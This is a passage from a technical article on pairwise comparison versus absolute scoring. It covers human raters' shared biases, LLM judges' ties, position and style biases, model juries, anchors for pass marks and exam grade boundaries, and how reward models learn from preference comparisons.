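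| Votes | Chance that the majority prefers the worse answer | Typical 95% interval for A's lead (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 92% | −0.44 to 2.14 |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 0.42 to 1.27 |
| 1,001 | Practically 100% | 0.71 to 0.98 |

With 11 votes, the interval still includes the possibility that B is better. With 101, it rules out the truth. We can write the estimate as

estimated gap = true gap + shared error + random error

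If B should lead A by 0.4 logits, the true gap (A minus B) is −0.4 and the shared error is about +1.25. More votes shrink the random error towards zero but don't change the shared error.

The SSR and split-half reliability can't detect this, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.

Filtering for agreement can increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose three people independently judge each of many pairs, each person picks the worse answer 70% of the time, and we keep only the pairs on which all three agree. They all pick the worse answer 34.3% of the time and the better one 2.7% of the time, so 93% of the labels we keep are wrong. Wang and colleagues raised agreement among their annotators from 0.489 to 0.878 by dropping outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner. This can remove careless work, but the higher agreement is not evidence that the majority was right.

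The 70% figure is only an illustration, and direct evidence that human raters favour length is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected, but they had capped answers at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which left little room for a difference. *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboard, can produce a version of it that controls for style. In principle, an analyst can control for length by adding a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model. But some longer answers really are better, and the analyst cannot tell from the votes alone whether raters chose a longer answer for its quality or its length.

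*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistent raters tend to err in a particular direction, so their errors do not cancel out. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points.

In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The annotators' separate helpfulness scores also favoured the second answer by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%, so neither method revealed the imbalance more clearly. Randomising the order of the answers would stop a preference for the second position from favouring any one model.

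Some evidence suggests that marking errors side by side exposes mistakes that raters would otherwise miss. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages translated from Chinese and found many accuracy errors that translators had marked side by side but not when they saw one translation at a time. But the translators in Zouhar and colleagues' trial marked fewer errors side by side, so the benefit is not consistent. Simply choosing the better answer is probably the least revealing method, because it doesn't record why the rater preferred that answer.

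None of these studies gave raters pairs in which the longer answer was known to be worse and then tested which method identified the worse answer. Anyone collecting judgements could add such pairs. If raters chose the longer, worse answer in 35 of 50 such pairs, the 95% interval for their error rate would be about 57% to 83%. That range is entirely above 50%, which is enough to show that collecting more votes would not help.

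## Language models as judges: comparing or scoring

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares pieces of work. Developers use LLM judges to rank AI systems, pick the best of several answers and label training data, because a model can evaluate thousands of items in the time an expert takes to read a few.

The main statistical argument for comparing is that it cancels differences in severity between judges. This argument is weaker for LLM judges than for people, because a single model with a fixed prompt can judge the whole batch, and any harshness then applies to every item. In that case, comparing can beat scoring only if the model's choices contain better information about quality than its scores do.

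### Scores that tie

Models often give the same score to answers of different quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. The test covered 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. Two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, although their reference scores tied only 16% of the time.

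These ties do most harm in best-of-N selection, in which a system writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one to use. If several answers share the top score, the pick among them is random. Picking by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21% of the gain that perfect picks would have brought over random ones. The usual check, correlation with the reference scores across the whole dataset, would not have revealed this, because the correlation was 0.47. Much of that agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor, which doesn't help a judge choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

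Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly.

| Result on the same 7,000 pairs | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over random picks | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 could often tell two answers apart even when it had given them the same score. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference scores did not, and the comparisons were right in 78.5% of these cases. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which flatters both methods.)

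Analysts can also recover this information without comparisons. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and analysts can use these probabilities to compute a weighted average. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both answers, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.9.

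Licht, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), using survey answers, campaign adverts and speeches in the US Congress. Plain scores from 1 to 9 bunched at a few values, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the adverts either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons did better than plain scores, but the weighted averages generally ordered the texts at least as well as comparisons did. The table gives rank correlations between the largest Qwen 2.5 model's results and a scale built from people's comparisons.

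| What the judge measured | Comparisons | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity of campaign adverts | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding in speeches | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The comparisons estimated the distances between texts more accurately than scoring on two of the three tasks, so scoring has a clearer advantage when only the order matters.

Comparing may help weaker models more than stronger ones. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had six open-weight models judge how hard medical licensing questions were. The models' comparisons predicted real difficulty better than their ratings did. The best system combined comparisons with other signals, such as whether models could answer the questions themselves, and its predictions correlated with real difficulty at 0.447 and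 0.494 on two exams. A single rating per question from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did almost as well, at 0.443 and 0.488.

### Where the scores sit

Comparing can look better than scoring even when it orders items no better. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the titles and abstracts of 232 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, chosen to cover the whole range of reviewers' scores. In one test the model scored each paper from 1 to 10. In another it compared 1,160 random pairs, ten per paper, and the researchers turned the results into ratings with the Elo formula from chess.

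The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.422 for scoring and 0.410 for comparing. But when Huang and Zhou rejected every paper below 6, scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had put below 6, while comparing rejected 66.4%.

Scoring failed because the model gave 97% of papers a score between 6 and 8, so almost none fell below the cutoff of 6. The ratings from comparisons had no natural position on the 1-to-10 scale, so Huang and Zhou stretched them to fill it. This put many papers below 6 regardless of how good the judgements were.

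To check this explanation, they ran both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions and looked at accept-or-reject decisions for the 8,655 papers not withdrawn. They set each method's cut-off to reject 59.5% of papers, the same share rejected under the reviewers' scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Calls per paper | Kappa, cut-off at 6 | Kappa, matched cut-off |
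|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three scores | 3 | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| 25 comparisons per paper | 12.5 | 0.076 | 0.079 |

With the cut-off in the right place, scoring did slightly better than pairwise comparison and used about a quarter as many calls. Neither method was good enough to use, since rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either.

Huang and Zhou also gave both methods five calls per paper on the 232 papers, enough for five scores or ten comparisons of each paper, since each comparison covers two papers. Averaging the five scores raised the correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, while the comparisons gave 0.410. This may understate what comparing can do, because Elo updates ratings one result at a time, so the ratings depend on the order of the results. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons at once would probably have done better.

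Landesberg's results were also less favourable to comparing when the judge had to choose from four answers instead of two. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, scoring all four answers achieved 26% of the possible gain on 100 prompts, and comparing all six pairs achieved 12%. With GPT-5, the figures were 80% and 69% on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and GPT-5's scores did far better on those 40 prompts than on the original 5,000, so the results are only weak evidence against comparing, but they do show that a judge's success with pairs may not carry over to larger sets.

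### When style decides a close call

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues gave four open-weight judges pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. One answer in each pair had a more assertive, wordy or flattering style. The researchers asked the judges to consider only how well the answers followed the instructions, so a tie was the correct result. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared the answers directly.

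Having to choose helped GPT-5 find real differences between answers, but it also led these judges to base their choices on irrelevant ones. When two answers are equally good, a judge that has to pick a winner must rely on some other difference, and style is the most visible one.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether style could change which answer a judge preferred. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models, and recorded each judge's preference. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when judges compared the answers and 9% of the time when they scored them. The judges compared every pair in both orders, so the order of the answers cannot explain the difference.

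Coarse scores account for some of this robustness. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never change its verdict, but it would be useless. However, scoring was also robust when one answer was really better than the other. When the researchers made answers that broke the formatting rules sound more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate.

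The MT-Bench result is less certain because nobody could check automatically that the rewriting left quality unchanged. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are well behind current ones, and newer judges may not share this weakness. If they do, a developer who uses comparisons to train or select an AI system could end up rewarding a confident tone. In a small test, Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

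### Order effects, cycles and conflicts

Many LLM judges change their choice when the two items swap places. This is called position bias, and its direction can depend on the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), Brocai and Becker had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for readability and students' essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. Its choice changed in 20% of the readability pairs, and in 97% of those cases it picked whichever text came first. On the essays, its choice changed in 27% of pairs, and it picked whichever essay came first in only 3% of those. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make judgments on another task worse.

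A judge can also contradict itself across several pairs. In a preference cycle, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More often, it calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. This second pattern can be reasonable, because the differences between A and B and between B and C may each be too small to notice, while the larger difference between A and C is not. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie if the judge changed its choice when the order of the pair was reversed. With that rule, almost all preference cycles disappeared, and most of the remaining contradictions involved ties.

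Scores and comparisons can conflict too. A judge may give A a 4 and B a 3 and then prefer B, or give both a 4 and then prefer A. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of inconsistency on answers to 580 questions and tested ways to reduce them. Its baseline methods were plain scores from 1 to 5 and comparisons in both orders, with a tie recorded if the two results differed.

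For scores, they asked for a number on a 100-point scale and took the average weighted by the model's probabilities. A finer scale alone may not be enough, since GPT-5 used only about 20 of the values available to it in Landesberg's test. For comparisons, they added up the probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
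| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The judge picked whichever answer came first, so counting only its choices gives a tie. The sums favour A, because the judge was surer about A when A came first than about B when B came first.

The next table shows the effect of these changes. A conflict is a pair on which scoring and comparing gave different results. A contradiction is a group of five answers with at least one inconsistent set of three. Accuracy is the share of comparisons that matched labels checked by people.

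| Judge | Conflicts | Contradictions | Accuracy of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Consistency improved much more than accuracy. For the 70B model, contradictions fell by about 70%, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Summing the two orders removes a preference for the first answer, because each answer appears first once, but it cannot remove a preference for long answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

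Many commercial models also do not reveal all the probabilities these methods need. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the probability of at least one of the nine possible scores was missing for more than 90% of texts. Analysts can instead ask for several scores and average them. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per answer cut first-place ties from 99% of prompts to 29% and raised the accuracy of the final pick from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring each answer once and rescoring only the top two when they were close gave 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

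### Whether faults in close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about overall rates of position bias and contradiction, because these faults occur mostly in close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, two close items are almost equally likely to win, so a wrong choice between them barely changes the ranking. If the better item leads by 3 logits, it should win about 95% of the time, so a wrong choice is strong evidence of a problem.

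They illustrated this with simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges that erred mainly on close pairs recovered the human ranking much better than those that erred on distant pairs.

They then tested real models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. The table covers four of the six judges and shows how often each kept its choice when the order of the two texts changed, for the quarter of pairs closest in readability and the quarter furthest apart. The last column gives the rank correlation between each judge's scale and the teachers' scale.

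| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its choice in most pairs, yet ranked the texts almost as well as the far more consistent GPT-5.4-nano. Across six judges and two sets of texts, ranking accuracy correlated 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs but only 0.25 with consistency on close ones. Its correlation with overall consistency was 0.56. With only 12 data points, that could reflect either chance or a real and fairly strong relationship, so the study does not show that overall consistency is uninformative.

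The argument also depends on what the ranking is for. It holds for a batch that varies widely, because swapping a few neighbours in the ranking does little harm. When a judge has to pick the best of several similar answers, or rank AI models that are nearly equal, most of the pairs that matter are close. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder.

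Landesberg's data show that easy pairs can hide a judge's weakness on close ones. When the answers were similar, GPT-5 gave the better one a higher score in about 68% of pairs without a tie. When one answer was deliberately bad, it did so in 98%. Adding these easy pairs to the test raised the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing between similar answers.

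These faults matter more with adaptive pairing because it selects close pairs. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good items 82% of the time, a 1.5-logit advantage for the first position. Suppose also that the software balances the order in which items appear and adjusts for this advantage.

| Gap between the items | Information without position bias | Information with position bias |
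|---|---|---|
| 0.67 logits | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 2 logits | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The close pair is about twice as informative as the distant one without position bias, but the two are nearly equal with it. This is because the bias stops the close pair from being an even contest in either order, and makes the distant pair one when the better item comes second. Strong position bias in an LLM judge therefore removes most of the benefit of adaptive pairing, but the risk of an inflated SSR remains.

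Huang and Zhou's results give another reason for caution. They also ran an eight-round Swiss tournament, a form of adaptive pairing, on the 232 papers, and its ranking correlated only 0.08 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.41 for random pairs. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it counted wins, losses and ties without accounting for the strength of each paper's opponents.

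### Repeated calls are not independent judges

Asking one model the same question ten times is more like asking one examiner ten times than asking ten examiners. The repeated answers show how much the model varies from call to call, but any mistaken standard of quality it learned in training affects all of them.

Software that treats the calls as independent will report too much certainty. For example, by the planning formula used earlier, a batch with a true standard deviation of 1.5 logits and ten comparisons per item has an error variance of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.77. If the analyst sends each pair to the model ten times, gets the same choice every time, and enters all ten results, the fitted scores stay the same, but the software divides the error variance by ten. The SSR rises to about 0.98, although the repeated calls add almost no information.

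Comparing new pairs avoids this duplication but not the shared error. Neither the SSR nor split-half reliability can detect that error, just as they cannot detect a bias that human raters share.

Huang and Zhou's data show that a model's scores can be much more consistent than accurate. When GPT-4o-mini scored all 11,513 papers three times, about 42% of the variance in a single score was stable from run to run. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the three scores has a reliability of about 0.68, but that average correlated only 0.20 with the reviewers' scores. Disagreement among the reviewers alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.81.

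Averaging also did not correct the model's tendency to score papers too high. On the smaller set of papers, the average of five scores agreed with reviewers no better than a single score did at the fixed cut-off of 6 (kappa was 0.046 for both).

### What a jury of models adds

Using several different models should help more than repeating one, because their errors may differ. The benefit depends on how much the errors have in common. If *m* judges have equally large errors and any two judges' errors correlate at *c*, the average of their judgements has an error variance of

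c + (1 − c)/m

times that of a single judge. With *c* = 0.5, eight models are worth about 1.8 independent judges, and no number of models is worth more than two.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested a jury of eight small open-weight models on summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had 16 summaries, which people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each model compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders.

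BT-σ adds a reliability setting for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model. It divides the gap between two items' scores by σ, which is larger for noisier judges. A 2-logit gap gives the better item an 88% chance of winning if σ is 1, but only 73% if σ is 2, because the gap then acts like 1 logit. The model estimates σ and the items' scores together, without human ratings, so erratic judges have less influence on the result.

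| Judges | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| One model, average of the eight | 0.39 |
| Best single model, Gemma 2 9B | 0.504 |
| All eight, weighted equally | 0.494 |
| All eight, weighted by BT-σ | 0.505 |

The jury was much better than a typical member but no better than the best one, which needed an eighth as many calls. A jury is therefore most useful when there are no human ratings to identify the best judge. If there is a small set of ratings, it may be better to use it to choose one good model.

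BT-σ estimates a judge's reliability mainly from its consistency. The estimates correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge produced cycles and at 0.72 with how well it matched human ratings. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most models are consistent and share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the bias can survive in the final ranking. The method cannot distinguish a biased majority from a correct one without outside evidence.

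### Calls and tokens

The main cost of using LLM judges is usually tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Under the workload formulas given earlier, comparisons take far more calls than single scores, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparison calls.

Each comparison also uses more tokens than a score because the model reads two items. In Landesberg's tests with four answers per prompt, a comparison used about 1.6 times as many tokens as a score with GPT-4.1-mini and 1.4 times as many with GPT-5.

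The table is based on an assumed 700 tokens per item, about the length of a 500-word essay, and 300 tokens per call for the instructions and reply. Scoring one item therefore takes 1,000 tokens, and comparing two takes 1,700.

| Method | Calls for 200 items | Tokens for 200 items | Calls for 1,000 items | Tokens for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score each | 200 | 0.2 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
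| Five scores each | 1,000 | 1 million | 5,000 | 5 million |
| 20 comparisons per item, one order | 2,000 | 3.4 million | 10,000 | 17 million |
| 20 comparisons per item, both orders | 4,000 | 6.8 million | 20,000 | 34 million |
| All pairs, one order | 19,900 | 34 million | 499,500 | 849 million |
| All pairs, both orders | 39,800 | 68 million | 999,000 | 1.7 billion |

Twenty comparisons per item, with each pair shown in one order, use as many tokens as 17 scores per item. Scores from one model would add little after the first few, because more scores reduce the random variation but not the error they share. An analyst would do better to spend the money on scores from a second model or on human checks.

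Judging every pair in both orders is often unnecessary when the aim is to place items on a scale. The analyst can randomise the order, add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for the effect of being shown first, and use the saved calls to compare new pairs. A new pair provides more evidence than a swapped pair, which mostly repeats the previous question. Judging both orders is worthwhile when the choice within a particular pair matters, as in best-of-two selection.

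A long reply from the judge can also cost more than having it read a second item. Landesberg found that asking a judge to reason step by step before scoring raised its output from 6 tokens to 287, while its accuracy fell from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts. This may not apply to other judges or tasks, but it is a reason to test whether reasoning helps before using it.

### AI judges in schools

Schools have started using LLM judges on the same kind of work that teachers compare. No More Marking began offering comparisons by language models in 2025. Exam organisations are interested too, and Cambridge University Press & Assessment supported Qian and colleagues' work on juries.

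No More Marking sells the service, so schools need a baseline for judging any agreement rate it reports between its AI and teachers. Even two excellent judges will often disagree about close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, two independent judges who share the same scale agree on a pair with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins. For random pairs, this averages about 70% in a batch with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and about 82% in a batch with a standard deviation of 3 logits. An agreement rate of 80% would therefore be well above the baseline for the first batch but slightly below it for the second.

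Brocai and Becker provide some evidence from outside the company. They had six small models compare 200 essays by American tenth-grade students on the same topic, and the resulting scales correlated 0.67 to 0.74 with human scores. These correlations are promising for small, cheap models, but they don't show whether the models rewarded the same qualities as the human markers.

A school could check an AI judge by having two teachers independently compare the same 200 random pairs of essays without seeing the AI's choices. If the AI agrees with each teacher about as often as the teachers agree with each other, it is probably a reasonable substitute for one of them on that task. With 200 pairs, each agreement rate is uncertain by about 6 percentage points. As with human raters, the school should also include some pairs in which the longer or more fluent essay is clearly worse.

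## Turning a relative scale into a pass mark or a training reward

Comparing two essays shows which is better, but not whether either deserves a pass. For AI output, this can be dangerous. Suppose a model writes ten answers about a child's dose of a medicine, and all ten recommend too much. When judges compare them, the least harmful answer wins most often and scores +2 logits, but ten safe answers could have produced the same scores.

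The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gaps between scores, so adding a constant *c* to every score changes none of its predictions. Collecting more comparisons therefore cannot determine *c*.

Each separately judged batch has its own unknown constant. Suppose Monday's three answers score 1, 0 and −1, and so do Tuesday's. Scores of 4, 3 and 2 would fit Tuesday's comparisons just as well, so the matching scores don't show that the batches are equally good. Without a comparison that connects the batches, directly or through other items, we can't tell whether Tuesday's worst answer beats Monday's best.

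### Adding anchors

A reference set, described earlier as a way to limit inflation, can also supply the zero point that a relative scale lacks. Its items, called anchors, keep fixed scores while judges compare new items with them. Experts locate the pass mark by reading the anchors in full and deciding which are good enough.

Here is an example with three anchors and one new answer, which judges compare ten times with each anchor:

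| Anchor | Fixed score | Experts' verdict | New answer's wins | Wins expected at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1.5 | Unacceptable | 9 | 9.2 |
| Middle | 0 | Just acceptable | 7 | 7.2 |
| High | 1.5 | Good | 4 | 3.6 |

The new answer won 20 of its 30 comparisons. Under the model, an answer with a score of 0 would win only 15 on average, so the software raises the score until the expected number of wins reaches 20, which happens at 0.94 logits. The standard error is 0.44 logits, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.8. The pass mark is the middle anchor's score of 0, so the answer passes narrowly, with the lower end of its interval just above the mark.

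Errors in the anchors' scores carry over to the new score. If the high anchor's true score is 1.0 instead of 1.5, the same wins put the new answer at 0.71, and the interval now includes the pass mark. The software can't detect the error because it treats the anchors' scores as exact. More comparisons with the same anchors would shrink the interval without correcting the error.

An error in the experts' verdict does more damage, because if they miss a dangerous mistake in the middle anchor, the pass mark is too low for every later item. A pass mark for safety also requires judges to compare answers specifically on safety, since an answer with one dangerous sentence may still beat the middle anchor on overall quality.

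*Using pairwise comparison and ordered exemplars* (Humphry, Adie and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar two-stage method for school writing. Judges first compare samples of work to build a scale, and several cut-offs are then set on it in a separate standard-setting stage.

### Linking schools and year groups

No More Marking's *Using anchors to link judging sessions* advises schools that links have been very stable when one script in five is an anchor. With anchors, the average score in a session no longer has to be zero, so a weaker group can score lower than last year's. The company also offers anchor scripts from its earlier national assessments, so that a single school can put its marks on the same scale.

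In summer 2026 the company had to both link the batches and find the level in a pilot with 14 secondary schools. AI judges first compared the work within each school, which gave every school marks from 0 to 40 on a 40-mark question, however strong its pupils were. Comparing a 20% sample from each school across schools then put all the marks on one scale, but the best pupil overall still got 40 by definition. To set the level, teachers marked a small sample with the official mark scheme, and the company adjusted the scale to fit their marks. The company reports that schools found the marks accurate, but gives no figures.

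Linking works best when the anchors are close in quality to the new work. In *Pairwise comparison scale extension using core linking sets* (2022), judges joined a scale of 162 primary-school essays to one of 111 secondary-school essays by comparing the 82 best primary essays with the 32 weakest secondary ones, in all 2,624 possible pairs. In simulations, the estimated gap between the two groups varied by 0.07 logits from run to run with this design and by 0.16 with the same number of randomly chosen links. The random links did worse partly because a third of the cross-group comparisons involved secondary essays with such one-sided results that they gave no information about the link. Even the better design overstated the true gap of 6.97 logits by 0.3.

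Anchors for AI output will become outdated quickly. If a new model beats every anchor from last year's models, the comparisons show that it is better but not by how much. The pass mark may still work, since it only requires beating a chosen anchor, but the scale needs new anchors at the top.

### Setting grade boundaries by comparison

Exam boards face a version of this problem every year. If this year's paper is harder than last year's, the same grade should require fewer marks. In the simplified pairs method described earlier, examiners compare scripts from the two papers without seeing the marks, and analysts work out the difference in marks at which either script is equally likely to win.

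Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020), in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, tested this method on a case with a known answer. They split a 100-mark GCSE mathematics paper into two 50-mark halves. The same 16,345 pupils had taken both, averaging 30.2 marks on the first half and 25.2 on the second, so the second was 5.0 marks harder.

Six experienced markers each compared 50 pairs of scripts, one from each half. When the two scripts had equal marks, the markers chose the one from the harder half about 80% of the time, so they allowed for difficulty. They didn't allow for it fully, because they were equally likely to choose either script when the one from the harder half had 3.4 fewer marks (95% interval 2.4 to 4.3), about a third less than the true gap between the halves.

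All six markers correctly favoured the harder half, and the estimate stayed within 2 marks of the statistical answer across the mark range. That is good accuracy for 300 judgements, which took roughly 20 hours. But the interval excludes 5.0, so the shortfall is not just sampling error, and more judgements of the same kind would not remove it. Benton and colleagues conclude that comparison can't replace statistical equating where shared pupils or questions make equating possible, which they rarely do in England's main exams.

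Research Matters' *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022) reports 13 pilots by OCR, an English exam board, covering 36 grade boundaries. The estimates from comparisons ranged from 8% of the available marks below the actual boundary to 8% above it, with an average difference of −1%. Six of the 36 differences were statistically significant. The actual boundaries were themselves decisions, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the comparisons were wrong. The standard error of a single boundary estimate was typically about 2.5% of the marks, so the 95% interval on an 80-mark paper is about 4 marks either way. OCR used the method to help set live boundaries for seven papers in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had removed the usual statistics.

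Errors in the scripts' existing marks can distort the boundary, just as errors in anchors distort new scores. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* tested this with simulations. According to Research Matters, the link withstood both a few wildly wrong marks and generally poorer marking, as long as there were enough comparisons. This makes sense because random errors in hundreds of scripts largely cancel. A consistent error would still shift the boundary. If markers had been 2 marks too harsh on only the sampled scripts from one year, the boundary would be off by about 2 marks.

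Errors can also build up over time. If a board links each year only to the year before, and each link has an independent standard error of 2 marks, the standard error after four links is 4 marks. A consistent bias grows faster, in proportion to the number of links. Linking each year directly to the original anchors avoids this build-up, as long as judges can still compare those anchors fairly with new work.

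### Decisions that need an order and decisions that need a level

A ranking is enough to decide which of several drafts to send, or which of two models to deploy when one must be deployed. Deciding whether to release an answer, refuse a request or pass a case to a person requires an absolute standard, because "none of these" has to be a possible result.

Best-of-N selection often mixes up the two, because the system sends the highest-scoring answer even if all N are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the scale a zero by letting the labeller reject every answer on offer. If each answer *i* has score R_i, and rejecting everything has a score of 0, the chance that the labeller picks answer *i* is

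P(pick *i*) = e^(R_i) / (1 + sum of e^(R_j) over all the answers)

A score is now the log of the odds that the labeller picks that answer rather than rejecting them all. A positive score means the answer is more likely than not to be acceptable when it is the only one offered. Some datasets already contain this information. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could say that neither answer was valid, but Rho and Lee note that its creators left those pairs out of training.

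Having a zero point did not by itself prevent false acceptances, in which the chosen answer had a positive score but was unacceptable. Rho and Lee tested their reward model on 1,000 prompts and found 104 false acceptances with one answer per prompt and 210 with the best of 32, even though average quality rose. The more answers the system writes, the more likely a bad one is to get a high score by luck.

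Raising the pass mark as N grows solves this. Suppose that 5% of answers to hard prompts score above zero. With 32 answers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%. Bringing that chance back to 5% requires a pass mark that only 0.16% of answers to hard prompts exceed. Rho and Lee set their pass marks this way and generated answers in two batches of 16, stopping early if one passed. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. If nothing passes, the system can send the case to a person.

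This was a small test in which a 270-million-parameter model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier with added noise stood in for human labellers. The size of the improvement might depend on those details, though the statistical argument doesn't.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In the exercises described so far, each item has its own score, and an item that nobody has compared has none. A reward model instead learns a rule that turns any prompt and answer into a number. For each pair in the training data, it scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a predicted chance that people preferred the winner. The training loss is

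loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.7, the predicted chance of that result is 62% and the loss is 0.47. If the model instead scores the loser 1 logit above the winner, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, mostly by correcting the scores of pairs like the second one.

The model can then score a single answer, so its output looks like an absolute grade, but the scale still has no fixed zero, and the zero can differ between prompts. The two answers in a training pair usually respond to the same prompt, so we could add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and nothing to the scores for another without changing the loss. A score of 3 on a tax question and 1 on a medical question therefore doesn't show that the tax answer is better.

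*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises adding a calibration step before using these scores for safety checks or to decide which system should handle a request. For example, people could label a few hundred answers as acceptable or not, and an analyst could use those answers as anchors to estimate how likely an answer with a given score is to be acceptable.

Comparing answers to different prompts could also help connect the scales. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that such comparisons can improve the labels, because the answers in a pair tend to differ more in quality. But judges would have to allow for some prompts being harder than others, and the mathematics markers only partly did that.

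Training an AI system does not require the scale to have a fixed zero point. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on robot learning, relies on an earlier proof that the best behaviour stays the same if we multiply every reward by a positive number and add a constant. The same holds if the constant differs between prompts, since the system can't choose its prompt. (Multiplying matters when training also penalises the system for moving away from its original behaviour, because it changes the size of the reward relative to the penalty.) A reward model can therefore be good enough to train a chatbot but unsuitable for deciding whether an answer is safe to release.

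### Rewards from rubrics

Many developers in 2025 and 2026 instead computed rewards from rubrics, with an LLM judge checking each criterion. For example, a rubric for loan advice might give 5 points for the correct interest rate, 3 for mentioning the early repayment fee and 2 for plain language. An answer that gives the correct rate in plain language but omits the fee earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

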